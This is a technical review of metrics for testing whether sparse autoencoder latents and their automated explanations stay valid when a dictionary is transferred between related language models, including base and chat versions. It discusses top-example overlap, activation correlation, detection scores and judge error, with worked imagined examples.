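Even at a correlation of 0.9, the two lists differ in about a third of their items. They overlap less for latents that fire more often. If the latent fires on 2,000 tokens instead of 200, the lists share only about 11 of their 20 items at the same correlation, because 20 tokens are then the top 1 percent of its firings instead of the top 10 percent. An apostrophe latent may fire almost equally strongly on thousands of apostrophes, in which case tiny differences decide which 20 make the list. Listing a fixed share of each latent's firings, such as the top 10 percent, makes rare and frequent latents easier to compare.

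If two lists of 20 items share two, the overlap is far above chance. Two lists drawn at random from a million tokens would share 0.0004 items on average. The overlap is therefore strong evidence that the latent responds to related text in the two models, even though the Jaccard index is low.

### When matching top examples mislead

The top examples from the two models can also agree when most of the latent's firings have changed, because top examples show only the strongest firings. Many latents respond to one thing when they fire strongly and to something broader when they fire weakly. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found an apostrophe latent that fires weakly on other punctuation.

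To see how much this matters, suppose a latent fires on 1,000 tokens, and a researcher divides its range of activations into four equal levels. The researcher reads a sample from each level and judges how often the label fits:

| Activation level | Firings | Label fits in source model | Label fits in target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter of the range | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Second quarter | 80 | 90% | 90% |
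| Third quarter | 200 | 60% | 60% |
| Lowest quarter | 700 | 20% | 5% |

The label fits every top example in both models, but it fits 35 percent of all firings in the source model and 25 percent in the target model. The top examples therefore don't show that the label already described the latent poorly in the source model, or that it fits even less well in the target model.

Sampling from several activation levels requires the same boundaries in both models, set after normalising the activations. Otherwise a difference in scale would move firings from one level to another. The source model's results are the baseline for each level, because if weak firings didn't fit the label in that model, their poor fit in the other model isn't a failure of the transfer.

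A narrow collection of text can also make it impossible to tell two meanings apart. Lee and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a translation model that causes the model to choose a masculine word. If every doctor in the text is a man and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "man" describe the neuron's firings equally well. Lee and colleagues also cite a refusal feature that researchers identified on chat-formatted text and that failed to generalise to web text.

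The same ambiguity can hide a change in a latent's meaning between two models. A latent might respond to doctors in the source model and to men in the target model. On Lee and colleagues' imagined text, its top examples and all its other firings would be the same in both models. More text of the same kind would not reveal the difference, so the researcher needs text in which only one of the two properties is present, such as passages about female doctors and male nurses. For a latent whose label came from web text, that may mean adding code, conversations or other languages to the comparison.

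### Agreement over every token

The paired record of activations, $a_{t,i}$ in the source model and $b_{t,i}$ in the target model, allows two measures that use all of a latent's firings. One is the Jaccard index of the firing tokens themselves:

$$J_i = \frac{\#\{t: a_{t,i}>0 \text{ and } b_{t,i}>0\}}{\#\{t: a_{t,i}>0 \text{ or } b_{t,i}>0\}}$$

$J_i$ ignores how strongly the latent fires, so changing the ranking of its tokens by activation has no effect. But it does depend on how often the latent fires. If a latent fires three times as often in the target model, $J_i$ cannot exceed 1/3, even if the latent still fires on every token it fired on in the source model. It is therefore worth also reporting the share of the source model's firings that remain in the target model and the share of the target model's firings that were already present in the source model.

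$J_i$ gives a firing just above zero the same weight as the strongest one. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), which compares latents from different layers of one model, avoids this by counting a latent as active only when it reaches at least 20 percent of its own maximum. The threshold is relative because maximum activations varied widely between latents on the study's 17.5 million tokens, so a fixed cut-off might exclude one latent entirely and include nearly every firing of another. Because the threshold hides changes in weak firings, a researcher can compute $J_i$ both with and without it.

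The other measure is the Pearson correlation of the activations over all tokens:

$$r_i = \frac{\sum_t (a_{t,i}-\bar a_i)(b_{t,i}-\bar b_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_{t,i}-\bar a_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_{t,i}-\bar b_i)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the latent's mean activations. Multiplying all of a latent's activations in one model by a constant does not change $r_i$, but a change of scale can affect $r_i$ if it moves tokens across the threshold.

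For a rare latent, most of the agreement comes from tokens on which it is silent in both models. Suppose it fires on the same few tokens in each model with mean strength $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, but in shuffled order. The means over all tokens are then close to zero, and the correlation is approximately

$$r_i \approx \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+s^2}$$

If $s$ is half of $\mu$, the correlation is 0.8, even though the latent's firing strengths in the two models are independent. The correlation would be 0 if computed only on the tokens where the latent fires in both models.

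The measures can disagree widely about the same latent. The table compares them for three imagined changes in a sample of a million tokens:

| Change in the target model | Shared items in top-20 lists | Overlap of firings ($J_i$) | Correlation ($r_i$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent fires on the same 200 tokens, with strengths shuffled | 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| It keeps 200 strong firings, but 800 weak ones move to other tokens | 20 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
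| It keeps its 200 firings and adds 400 of similar strength | 7 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the strong firings have an activation of about 5 and the weak ones 1. The correlation uses squared activations, so each strong firing counts about 25 times as much as a weak one, and the 800 firings that moved barely affect the result. In the first row, the firings overlap perfectly, but the top examples are almost entirely different. A researcher would need more than one column to tell these three latents apart.

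### How high a correlation to expect

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, provide some reference values for activation correlation. They compared Pythia-160M with a model of similar size based on Mamba, an architecture that processes sequences without the attention heads of a transformer. They trained separate SAEs on the two models, ran a million tokens through both, and searched all layers of the Mamba model for the latent that correlated best with each Pythia latent. They then repeated the search with less and less difference between the two sides:

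| What the Pythia latents were matched against | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs for the Mamba model | 0.681 |
| SAEs for Pythia trained from another random start | 0.725 |
| A second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |

A random dictionary gave an average below 0.2, which is above zero only because each latent was paired with its best match among hundreds of thousands. In a transferred dictionary, latent 4,071 is always compared with latent 4,071, so chance correlation for a rare latent is close to zero. The upper values don't apply to a transferred dictionary either, because they include the randomness of training a second SAE. A frozen dictionary adds no such randomness, so a latent that kept its meaning after light fine-tuning should score well above 0.8.

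When Wang and colleagues read the matched pairs, they found that those with a correlation near 1 were mostly simple latents that fire on one particular token. A pair for the phrase "more or less" scored 0.830. Latents with more complex meanings mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. In one pair that scored 0.355, the Pythia latent responded to kinds of intellectual works, such as treatises and biographies, and the Mamba latent to long words related to books, videos and events. Wang and colleagues suggest that two complex latents can share a theme but fire most strongly on different instances of it. They also had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each latent from its ten top examples, and simpler latents tended to have better matches in other models.

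A single cut-off, such as a correlation of 0.7, would therefore reject many complex latents whose meaning is intact. Researchers also most want to keep these latents, because simple ones, such as a latent for the phrase "more or less", detect text that can be found without an SAE. A fairer test compares each latent's correlation with its correlation in a control model that had ordinary further training.

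### Fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2b and Mistral-7B

An early study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk and colleagues, 2024), measured the activation correlation of individual latents in frozen dictionaries. Kutsyk and colleagues compared the first-generation Gemma-2b with a version fine-tuned to write Python code, and Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The Gemma version had been instruction-tuned first, so it was two steps away from the base model. They ran 256,000 tokens from each SAE's training data through both models of a pair, then sampled 1,000 latents per pair that fired on between 0.001 and 10 percent of tokens.

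| Measure | Gemma-2b and Python version | Mistral-7B and mathematics version |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of activations | 0.669 | 0.965 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Variance explained, fine-tuned model | −10.27 | 0.58 |
| Average correlation of a latent's activations | 0.39 | 0.958 |
| Average similarity of a latent's logit weights | 0.952 | 0.9996 |

In Mistral, most latents had correlations between 0.9 and 1. In Gemma, reconstruction had collapsed completely, but about 10 percent of latents still had a correlation above 0.8. This suggests that some labels may still hold even when reconstruction fails. Kutsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the 10 percent could be noise, and they did not read the latents' examples to check.

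The correlations may be noisy because the sample was small. A latent that fires on 0.001 percent of tokens fires only two or three times in 256,000, so its correlation depends on whether its activations in the two models match on those few tokens. Outliers could also have affected the averages. Kutsyk and colleagues removed tokens with abnormally large activations from the reconstruction results but not from the correlations. In Mistral, these were 0.7 percent of tokens, or about 1,800. If a latent fires at 100 on such tokens in both models and at around 1 everywhere else, its correlation will be near 1 even if its activations on ordinary text don't match. The first token of each text is a common outlier, and its activations were almost identical in the base and fine-tuned models, so part of Mistral's 0.958 could have come from there.

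The last row of the table looks like strong evidence that the latents kept their effect on the output, but it isn't. A latent's *logit weights* are the amounts by which its decoder direction raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. They are the product of the decoder direction $W_{d,i}$ and the unembedding matrix $U$, which turns the final residual stream into token scores:

$$v_i^A = W_{d,i}\,U_A, \qquad v_i^B = W_{d,i}\,U_B$$

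A frozen dictionary has the same $W_{d,i}$ for both models, so the similarity of $v_i^A$ and $v_i^B$ measures only how much fine-tuning changed the unembedding matrix. A latent that never fired in the target model could still score 0.99. Kutsyk and colleagues noticed this soon after publishing and added a correction saying that the score is easy to misread.

### Structural and semantic latents after stitching

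Kutsyk and colleagues' averages do not show which kinds of latents transfer best. To examine this, Chen and colleagues divided the latents in their stitched dictionaries into *structural* ones, which respond to the form of a sentence, and *semantic* ones, which respond to its content.

They took sentences from a large text collection and had the language model Gemma-2-9b-it rewrite each one five times. The rewrites kept the punctuation, grammar and function words but replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with unrelated ones. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent for the last comma of a list fires on both sentences, while a latent for food fires only on the first. They called a latent structural if it consistently fired somewhere in all six versions of a sentence (the original and its five rewrites), and semantic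 otherwise.

To score how well a latent transferred, they did not use its activation alone. They multiplied the activation by the latent's logit weight for the token that actually came next, $y_t$, and correlated this product between the two models:

$$\text{Corr}_t\big(a_{t,i}\,v^A_{i,y_t},\; b_{t,i}\,v^B_{i,y_t}\big)$$

The product estimates how much the latent contributed to predicting the next token. The logit weights are informative here, unlike in a frozen dictionary, because the stitch changes the decoder direction. A low score can occur either because the latent fires on different text or because it fires on the same text but pushes the prediction toward different tokens.

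From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents split into a group that transferred very well and a group that transferred badly, so they made up most of both ends of the distribution. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Pythia and Gemma pairs. They published the results as histograms and set no threshold for successful transfer, so the share of each type that transferred successfully is unknown. They suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific semantic features, while the more structural parts of the representation stay similar.

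Chen and colleagues also offer the less interesting explanation that some semantic latents may have failed because the stitch gave their directions too little weight, even though the larger model represents the same features. The stitch minimises squared error, which favours directions that account for more of the variance in the activations. Structural latents tend to have such directions because they fire more often.

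Firing frequency may also have affected which latents were sorted as structural, because a latent that fires often is more likely to fire in all six versions of a sentence by chance. In a 30-token sentence, a latent that fires on a random 10 percent of tokens has a 96 percent chance of firing at least once, and a 77 percent chance of doing so in all six versions. A latent that fires on a random 0.1 percent of tokens has almost no chance of firing in all six. Comparing structural and semantic latents that fire equally often would show how much of the difference between them remains.

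The categories are also imprecise. Because the rewrites keep function words, a latent that fires only on the word "But" counts as structural, while a latent for words ending in "-bility" counts as semantic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is noisy.

Function words do worse when the comparison is between two SAEs trained on the same model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched 474 pairs of latents from two types of SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. The two SAEs converged in 93 percent of cases for tokens from code and mathematics, such as "createElement", but in only 29 percent for function words. The study's explanation is that function words are frequent enough for several latents to share them, and each SAE divides them among its latents differently. This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, because a stitched dictionary keeps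 the original division, but it suggests that latents for common words could be less stable in an adapted dictionary, where training can change that division.

### Active latents where base and chat models diverge

Galichin and colleagues measured agreement token by token instead of latent by latent. On tokens where the base and chat models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, the two models' sets of active latents had a Jaccard index between 0.1 and 0.5.

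Their dictionaries allow 100 active latents per token, so the number of shared latents is

$$s = \frac{200J}{1+J}$$

An index of 0.1 therefore means that about 18 of every 100 active latents are shared, and an index of 0.5 means that about 67 are. On these tokens, fine-tuning replaced roughly a third to four fifths of the active latents.

It is hard to judge how low this is because Galichin and colleagues do not report a chance level. Two random sets of 100 latents from a dictionary of 65,536 would share 0.15 on average, far below even 18, but dense latents, which fire on many tokens, raise the chance level. On two unrelated tokens, the expected number of shared latents is $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the firing frequency of latent $i$. If 50 latents each fire on half of all tokens, they alone contribute 12.5, for an index of about 0.07. Galichin and colleagues could have estimated the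 chance level by comparing the base model's latents on one token with the chat model's latents on another.

Models that were trained separately can reach higher overlaps. *One Adapter Pair per Model* reports an average index of 0.59 to 0.61 between the 32 most active latents in pairs of models from different families, which is about 24 shared latents out of 32. Pairs that included OLMo, which the SAE had not been trained on, scored just as high. For single latents, the index was 0.85 for one that responds to cardinal numbers and 0.82 for one that responds to nationalities. The comparison with Galichin and colleagues' result is not fair, because the SAE in this paper was trained to serve several models at once and the study did not select tokens on which the models diverged. Without Galichin and colleagues' overlap on the remaining tokens, we cannot tell how much of their low figure comes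 from the selection.

The index also gives the same weight to the strongest latent on a token and the 100th strongest. In a TopK dictionary, latents compete for a fixed number of places, so those near the cut-off can easily replace one another. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that even in SAEs without a fixed number of active latents, adding compatible adjectives to a noun in the prompt can make latents drop out, although the model is unchanged. A different set of active latents is therefore not enough to show that any of them changed meaning.

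An index weighted by activation reduces the effect of the weakest latents:

$$J_t^{w} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_{t,i},\,b_{t,i})}{\sum_i \max(a_{t,i},\,b_{t,i})}$$

Suppose 60 latents are active at 2.0 in both models, and each model has 40 others that are active only in that model, at 0.2. The ordinary index is 60/140, or 0.43, and the weighted index is 120/136, or 0.88. If Galichin and colleagues' low overlaps came mostly from weak latents, the weighted index would be higher.

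### Changed use or changed meaning

Galichin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as *feature drift*, in which fine-tuning reuses existing features in new contexts instead of creating new ones. They recognise that the dictionary could also represent the chat model poorly, but reject this explanation because the base SAE's reconstruction was only 7 to 9 percent worse on the chat model.

That figure is an average over all tokens of chat text, whereas the overlaps come from selected tokens of web text. For the selected tokens, the SAE's reported squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations. If both activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.85, their squared distance is 0.3, so the SAE's squared error is 9 to 21 percent of the chat activation's squared length. The SAE seems to reconstruct the activations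 on these tokens reasonably well.

Even when reconstruction is good, each latent may stand for the same feature as before, with the chat model applying that feature to different text, or it may now stand for something else. Gupte and colleagues' argument that reconstruction does not identify individual latents applies here too. If two latents traded places, for example, reconstruction would be perfect but the overlap would be zero. Chopra correctly reasons that when a frozen dictionary gives different outputs after fine-tuning, the model's representation must have shifted, but the shift could be in which text the model applies a feature to or in what a latent stands for.

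There is some reason to favour Galichin and colleagues' interpretation. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and it is probably easier to activate an existing feature in new situations than to give its direction a new meaning. But the overlap figures do not test this, because they measure agreement token by token, while a label describes a single latent. The average overlap could be the same whether every latent changed a little or some changed completely and others not at all.

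Whether a latent can fire on different text in another model without changing its meaning depends on what it represents. Some latents represent something in the text, such as an apostrophe, which is the same for both models. If an apostrophe latent starts to fire on brackets, its label has become less accurate. Other latents represent a property of the model's own processing, such as an intention to refuse a request. A chat model may intend to refuse where the base model would have continued the text, so this latent can fire on new text and still mean the same thing.

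Suppose a refusal latent fires on 100 tokens in the base model and 300 in the chat model, and 90 of the old firings remain. The Jaccard index is 90/310, or 0.29. The 210 new firings may come from two very different kinds of text:

| | Changed use | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Old firings that remain | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| New firings where the model is about to refuse | 190 of 210 | 20 of 210 |
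| Jaccard index | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Firing frequency, overlap and the number of remaining firings are identical in both columns. To tell the columns apart, the researcher has to examine the tokens on which the latent fires in only one model, for instance by testing whether the latent's explanation still describes them. The text alone is enough to decide this if the explanation describes a property of the text, but if it describes a property of the model's processing, the researcher also needs to know what the model does next, such as whether it refuses.

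It also helps to test both models on passages where the feature is clearly present. For the refusal latent, these could be dialogues where someone has already begun to decline a request. If the latent fires on them in both models, it still detects refusal, and its new firings on bare requests are more likely to reflect a change of use. If it no longer fires on them in the chat model, a change of meaning or the loss of the feature is more likely.

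Researchers can also try to produce the chat model's behaviour in the base model without changing any weights. They give both models the same prompt, in which an assistant refuses several harmful requests before a new one arrives. If the base model tends to refuse and the latent fires in both models, it probably tracks the coming refusal in both. If the base model refuses but the latent does not fire there, either the latent has acquired a new meaning in the chat model or the base model refuses through another mechanism. If the base model does not refuse, the test is inconclusive. In Galichin and colleagues' case study of refusal, mostly different latents responded to harmful requests in the base and chat models. However, the two models received differently formatted prompts, so the study cannot show whether the latents kept their meaning.

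## Whether the automated explanation still fits

Token-by-token agreement shows where a latent's firings have changed, but not whether its automated explanation still describes them. To check that, a researcher can write a new explanation from the target model's firings and compare it with the old one, or test how well the old explanation predicts those firings.

### Writing and scoring an explanation

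Korznikov and colleagues used a typical procedure to evaluate their dictionaries:

1. Pick 200 latents at random, leaving out dead ones.
2. For each latent, collect up to 15 of its top-activating passages, and have a language model (GPT-4o-mini) write a short description of what they have in common.
3. Build a test set of 100 passages. The latent fires on 50 of them, at varying strengths, and is silent on the other 50, which are random.
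4. Give a second copy of the language model the description and the passages, and ask it to judge whether the latent fires on each one.
5. Compute the share of correct answers.

This share is the latent's *detection score*. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If $H$ is the share of firing passages to which the judge answers yes, and $C$ is the share of silent passages to which it answers no, then

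$$\text{score} = \frac{H + C}{2}$$

A score of 0.75 can come from an explanation that is too narrow ($H$ = 0.5, $C$ = 1) or too broad ($H$ = 1, $C$ = 0.5), so $H$ and $C$ are worth reporting separately.

An explanation can get a near-perfect detection score and still fit many more passages than the latent fires on, because the latent fires on half the test passages but on far fewer in ordinary text. Suppose the latent fires on 1 in 1,000 ordinary passages, and its explanation fits all of those and 2 percent of the rest. The detection score is 0.99. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, the explanation fits about 2,100, roughly twenty times the 100 on which the latent fires.

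The explanation also depends on which examples the language model is given. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten random passages on which the latent fires, with the firing tokens marked, and ten on which it does not fire. Random examples include weak firings, which top-activating examples leave out, and the passages without firings help the language model identify what the explanation should exclude.

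### Comparing two explanations or rescoring the old one

To compare explanations, a researcher generates one from the latent's firings in each model and has a judge decide whether the two agree. Every step can introduce errors. Even within one model, two explanations generated from different samples of a latent's firings will often differ, so the researcher needs the agreement rate for such pairs as a ceiling for the agreement rate between models.

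Differently worded explanations can describe the same latent. One might be "numbers in legal citations" and the other "volume and page numbers of court reports". A judge given only these explanations could call them related but different, even though they predict almost the same activations.

Identical explanations, on the other hand, can hide a change if they are vague. One of Jiang and colleagues' examples of good labels begins "A statement about a subject's inherent qualities, characteristics, or established facts". It predicted its latent's firings with 80 percent accuracy, but the same words could describe many latents that fire on quite different text. Explanations may also match because the top examples are the same, even if most of the weaker firings have changed.

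The result also depends on what the judge counts as agreement. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare latent labels with known differences between datasets and score each pair 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for an unrelated one. One example in their instructions treats the topic of sports and the topic of a sports team recruiting new members as the same. This is reasonable for their purpose, but a judge with these instructions would probably also treat "numbers" and "numbers in legal citations" as the same.

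Rescoring the old explanation is more direct because it needs no new explanation and no comparison of wordings. The old explanation predicts which passages make the latent fire, and the target model's firings show whether the prediction is correct. A new explanation can still help to interpret the result if the researcher scores both explanations in both models. The imagined scores below show four possible outcomes:

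| | Old explanation, source model | Old explanation, target model | New explanation, source model | New explanation, target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Changed meaning | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Same meaning, poor old explanation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No good explanation in the target model | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

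Only the old explanation's score in the target model is evidence of whether the latent kept its meaning. The new explanation scores 0.90 there whether the meaning stayed the same or changed, so a high score for a new explanation shows only that the latent's behaviour in the target model is easy to describe.

### A latent that widens from legal citations to all numbers

The old explanation can still score well after a large change in the latent if the test uses the wrong passages. Suppose a latent fires on numbers in legal citations in the source model but on all numbers in the target model, and the judge always applies the old explanation, "numbers in legal citations", correctly. The score will not drop if the test passages contain no numbers outside legal citations.

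The obvious test reuses the source model's 100 passages. Of these, 50 contain legal citations and 50 are random passages on which the latent did not fire. If 5 of the random passages contain another number, such as a date, the latent now fires on them but the judge still answers no, so the score falls only from 1.00 to 0.95.

Choosing other passages gives very different results for the same latent. In the table, the old explanation scores 1.00 in the source model on every set of passages. The second row applies if legal citations still cause the latent's strongest firings in the target model, and the third applies if they account for a tenth of all its firings there.

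| Test passages | Old explanation's score in the target model |
|---|---|
| 50 firing passages from the source model, 50 random silent ones | 0.95 |
| 50 top-activating passages from the target model, 50 on which the latent is silent there | 1.00 |
| 50 random firing passages from the target model, 50 on which the latent is silent there | 0.55 |
| 50 passages on which both models' latents fire, 50 on which only the target model's does | 0.50 |

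The judge sees only the explanation and the passage, so its answer is the same for both models. If the latent fires in both models or in neither, the answer is right for both or wrong for both. Where it fires in only one, the answer is right for exactly one of them. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the numbers of such passages on which the answer is right for the source and target models. In a test of $N$ passages, the scores then differ by

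$$S_B - S_A = \frac{g_B - g_A}{N}$$

In the first test, the firings differ on only 5 passages, so the score can't change by more than 0.05, however badly the explanation fits the latent's new firings. In the last test, they differ on 50 passages. The judge's answers on those 50 are all correct for the source model, so the score drops by the full 0.50.

A random sample of the target model's firings also reveals this change, but it would miss the opposite one. Suppose a latent fires on all numbers in the source model but only on legal citations in the target model, and its old explanation is "numbers". All its remaining firings fit the explanation. Only passages that contain numbers but don't make the latent fire lower the score, and if 5 of 50 random non-firing passages contain numbers, the score is still 0.95. To detect both kinds of change, the test must include passages on which only the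 target model's latent fires and passages on which only the source model's does.

Passages selected because the firings differ exaggerate the size of a change. The last test in the table gives 0.50 whether the latent gained 100 firings on other numbers or 9,000. To find out how well the explanation fits the target model's firings as a whole, the researcher has to weight the two groups of firings by their size:

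$$\text{fit} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}\,q_{\text{both}} + n_{B}\,q_{B}}{n_{\text{both}} + n_{B}}$$

Here $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number of passages on which the latent fires in both models, $n_B$ is the number on which it fires only in the target model, and each $q$ is the share of passages in that group for which the judge answers yes. Suppose the latent fires in both models on 1,000 passages with legal citations. If it also fires on 100 passages with other numbers, but only in the target model, the explanation still fits 91 percent of the passages on which it fires there. If there are 9,000 such passages instead of 100, the explanation fits 10 percent.

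Even a well-designed test fails if the explanation is vague. Suppose a latent labelled "legal text" fires on citations in the source model but on judges' names in the target model. The judge scoring the explanation sees 50 passages where the latent fires only in the source model and 50 where it fires only in the target model. It answers yes every time, so the score is 0.50 in both models. This is no better than guessing, which means that the explanation is too broad to tell the old firings from the new ones, so the lack of a drop doesn't show that the meaning survived. The researcher could then describe the change itself by adapting Jiang and colleagues' labelling method, using passages where the latent fires only in the target model as positive examples and passages where it fires only in the source model as negative ones.

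### High scores for partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether high detection scores show that a dictionary has learned anything meaningful. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while holding some weights at or near random values. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The explanations for that dictionary scored 0.88 on average, and those for an ordinary dictionary scored 0.90. Each figure comes from a single run.

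This result is less surprising than it sounds. An explanation describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and training could change the encoder freely in this version. Training could also change the decoder considerably. A decoder direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction perpendicular to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

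Another version is more relevant to transferred dictionaries. Its encoder directions were random, and training changed only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30 percent of the latents still scored above 0.7. If fine-tuning scrambled a model's residual stream so thoroughly that the old encoder directions were effectively random in it, perhaps a similar share of the latents in a frozen dictionary would get new explanations that scored well, even though none had kept its meaning. The comparison is rough, because a frozen dictionary's thresholds do not adjust to the target model.

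The old explanations would not benefit in the same way, because they describe the text on which the latents fired before the change. If the directions had become random, their scores should fall to about chance level.

### Detection scores and firing frequency

The research group EleutherAI scored explanations for more than 7,000 latents from two TopK sparse autoencoders, which were trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M but started from different random weights. It tested each explanation on 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the explanations below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. Some explanations scored well even though their latents had no close counterpart in the other autoencoder.

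The latents that fired most often had the lowest scores. EleutherAI suggests that its method may have produced poor explanations for them, or that they may have no simple meaning. The test may also work poorly for these latents. Half of it uses passages where the latent doesn't fire, and those passages are unusual for a latent that fires somewhere in almost every ordinary one.

If a latent becomes dense in the target model, its score may fall partly because the passage-level test no longer works well, not only because the old explanation has stopped fitting. The researcher can mark single tokens and ask the judge whether the latent fires on each. The researcher should also compare the latent's score with those of other latents that fire about as often.

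### Latents that stay silent on matching text

If a detection test picks its non-activating passages at random, it rarely includes text that fits the explanation but does not make the latent fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for such cases directly by measuring a latent's *sensitivity*, the probability that it fires on text similar to the examples that activate it.

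For each latent, the researchers collected 15 short passages on which it fires, including the 10 on which it fires most strongly. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it to write 10 new texts of the same kind, and measured the share of the new texts on which the latent fired. They deliberately left out the latent's explanation. In early trials, including it made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some explanations were too general. If a latent does not fire on text written from its explanation, the problem could be either the latent or the explanation.

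They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with a detection score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24. Some of the 82 may have fired so rarely by chance, since a latent that fires on 80 percent of such texts in general has about a 3 percent probability of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Chance is very unlikely to explain the results for the 23.

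The new texts could have been poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the original examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of the texts that had not activated a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 percent of real activating passages.

The results cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents sampled. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely and those that often stopped firing when their own examples were shortened. Detection tests that use shortened passages can have the same problem, because shortening can remove the context a latent needs to fire.

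A researcher could use the same method to check a transferred latent, by generating new texts from the source model's examples and running them through both models. If the latent fires on nine out of ten texts in the source model but three out of ten in the target model, it has probably stopped responding to much of its old text. If it fires on only three in both, its sensitivity was already low before the transfer. The test can't detect whether a latent has started responding to more kinds of text, because a latent that used to fire on legal citations and now fires on all numbers would still fire on every new citation.

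### Old labels on new text

An explanation may also fit badly because the text has changed. Jiang and colleagues tested this with two dictionaries from the company Goodfire, one for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.3 70B, whose labels came from chat conversations. They applied each dictionary and its labels to three sets of 1,000 documents, taken from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. A language model then judged which documents fit each label.

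Jiang and colleagues then computed the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of documents activating the latent that also fit its label, and recall is the share of documents fitting the label that also activate the latent. For the 70B dictionary, the old labels' scores were distributed similarly across all three collections. The 8B dictionary's scores were also fairly stable but more spread out. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the latents are fairly robust to a change of subject matter.

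They also wrote new labels from each collection. With these labels, the 70B dictionary scored clearly higher than the 8B dictionary on GPT-5's replies, which resemble the text both dictionaries were trained on. But the two scored about the same on the other collections.

Similar distributions do not show that each label fits equally well in every collection. Jiang and colleagues sampled 100 latents that were active in more than a tenth of the documents in the collection being studied, which excluded rare latents and may have produced different samples for different collections. In a separate experiment, they searched for documents with a given property, such as a cautious tone, by matching the query to latent labels. Relabelling all the latents using text from the Pile and chat conversations improved the search on similar text, so the old labels must have been imperfect there.

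Each dictionary stayed with its own model in these experiments, so they measure the effect of new text, not of a transfer.

### Labels from a different method

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) label latents without asking a language model for explanations. They use the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each latent, they compute the share of a post's tokens on which it fires and predict that the post has a certain tag if this share is above a threshold. They choose pairs of latents and tags using a version of the F1 score that does not depend on how common the tag is.

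They then tested the labels by steering Gemma-2-9b-it, holding a latent's activation at a fixed high value while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model judged whether the answers included the labelled topic, followed the instruction and were fluent. Latents labelled from several Stack Exchange forums steered about as well as a reference method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and clearly better than 100 random latents with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of automated explanations.

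The new labels may not account for all of this improvement, because the latents were different too. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random latents even with the Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from choosing latents that were easier to steer. The random latents also came from less sparse dictionaries, though sparsity made little difference in a separate test.

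The label determines what the judge looks for, so one latent can pass with one label and fail with another. A comparison between two models therefore has to use the same label in both. If a researcher tests a Neuronpedia label in the source model and a Stack Exchange tag in the target model, a difference in scores could come from the labelling method alone.

Tags could also provide a check that needs no judge. The researcher would run both models on the same posts and compute the latent's precision and recall for its tag in each. If a baseball latent starts to fire on all sports, its precision for the "baseball" tag falls, and if it narrows to one league, its recall falls. Tags have errors, since users often leave out secondary topics, but the errors are the same for both models.

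### Judge errors and the source model's score

Judges make mistakes even on simple labels. Jørgensen and Hansen give examples of steered text in which the judge missed a topic that was clearly present. When steered with the latent for "cavalry", the model wrote about a hungry horse, and with the one for "spain" it wrote a code comment in Spanish. The judge gave both the lowest score for including the topic. A judge in a detection test faces much the same question of whether a passage fits a label.

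Errors can hide part of a real change. Take the 50 passages with legal citations and the 50 with other numbers on which only the target model's latent fires. A perfect judge gives scores of 1.00 in the source model and 0.50 in the target model. If the judge answers wrongly on a random 20 percent of passages, the source score falls to 0.80 and the target score stays at 0.50, so the drop shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30. In general, if a share $e$ of answers is wrong at random, the expected drop is

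$$(1-2e) \times \text{drop with a perfect judge}$$

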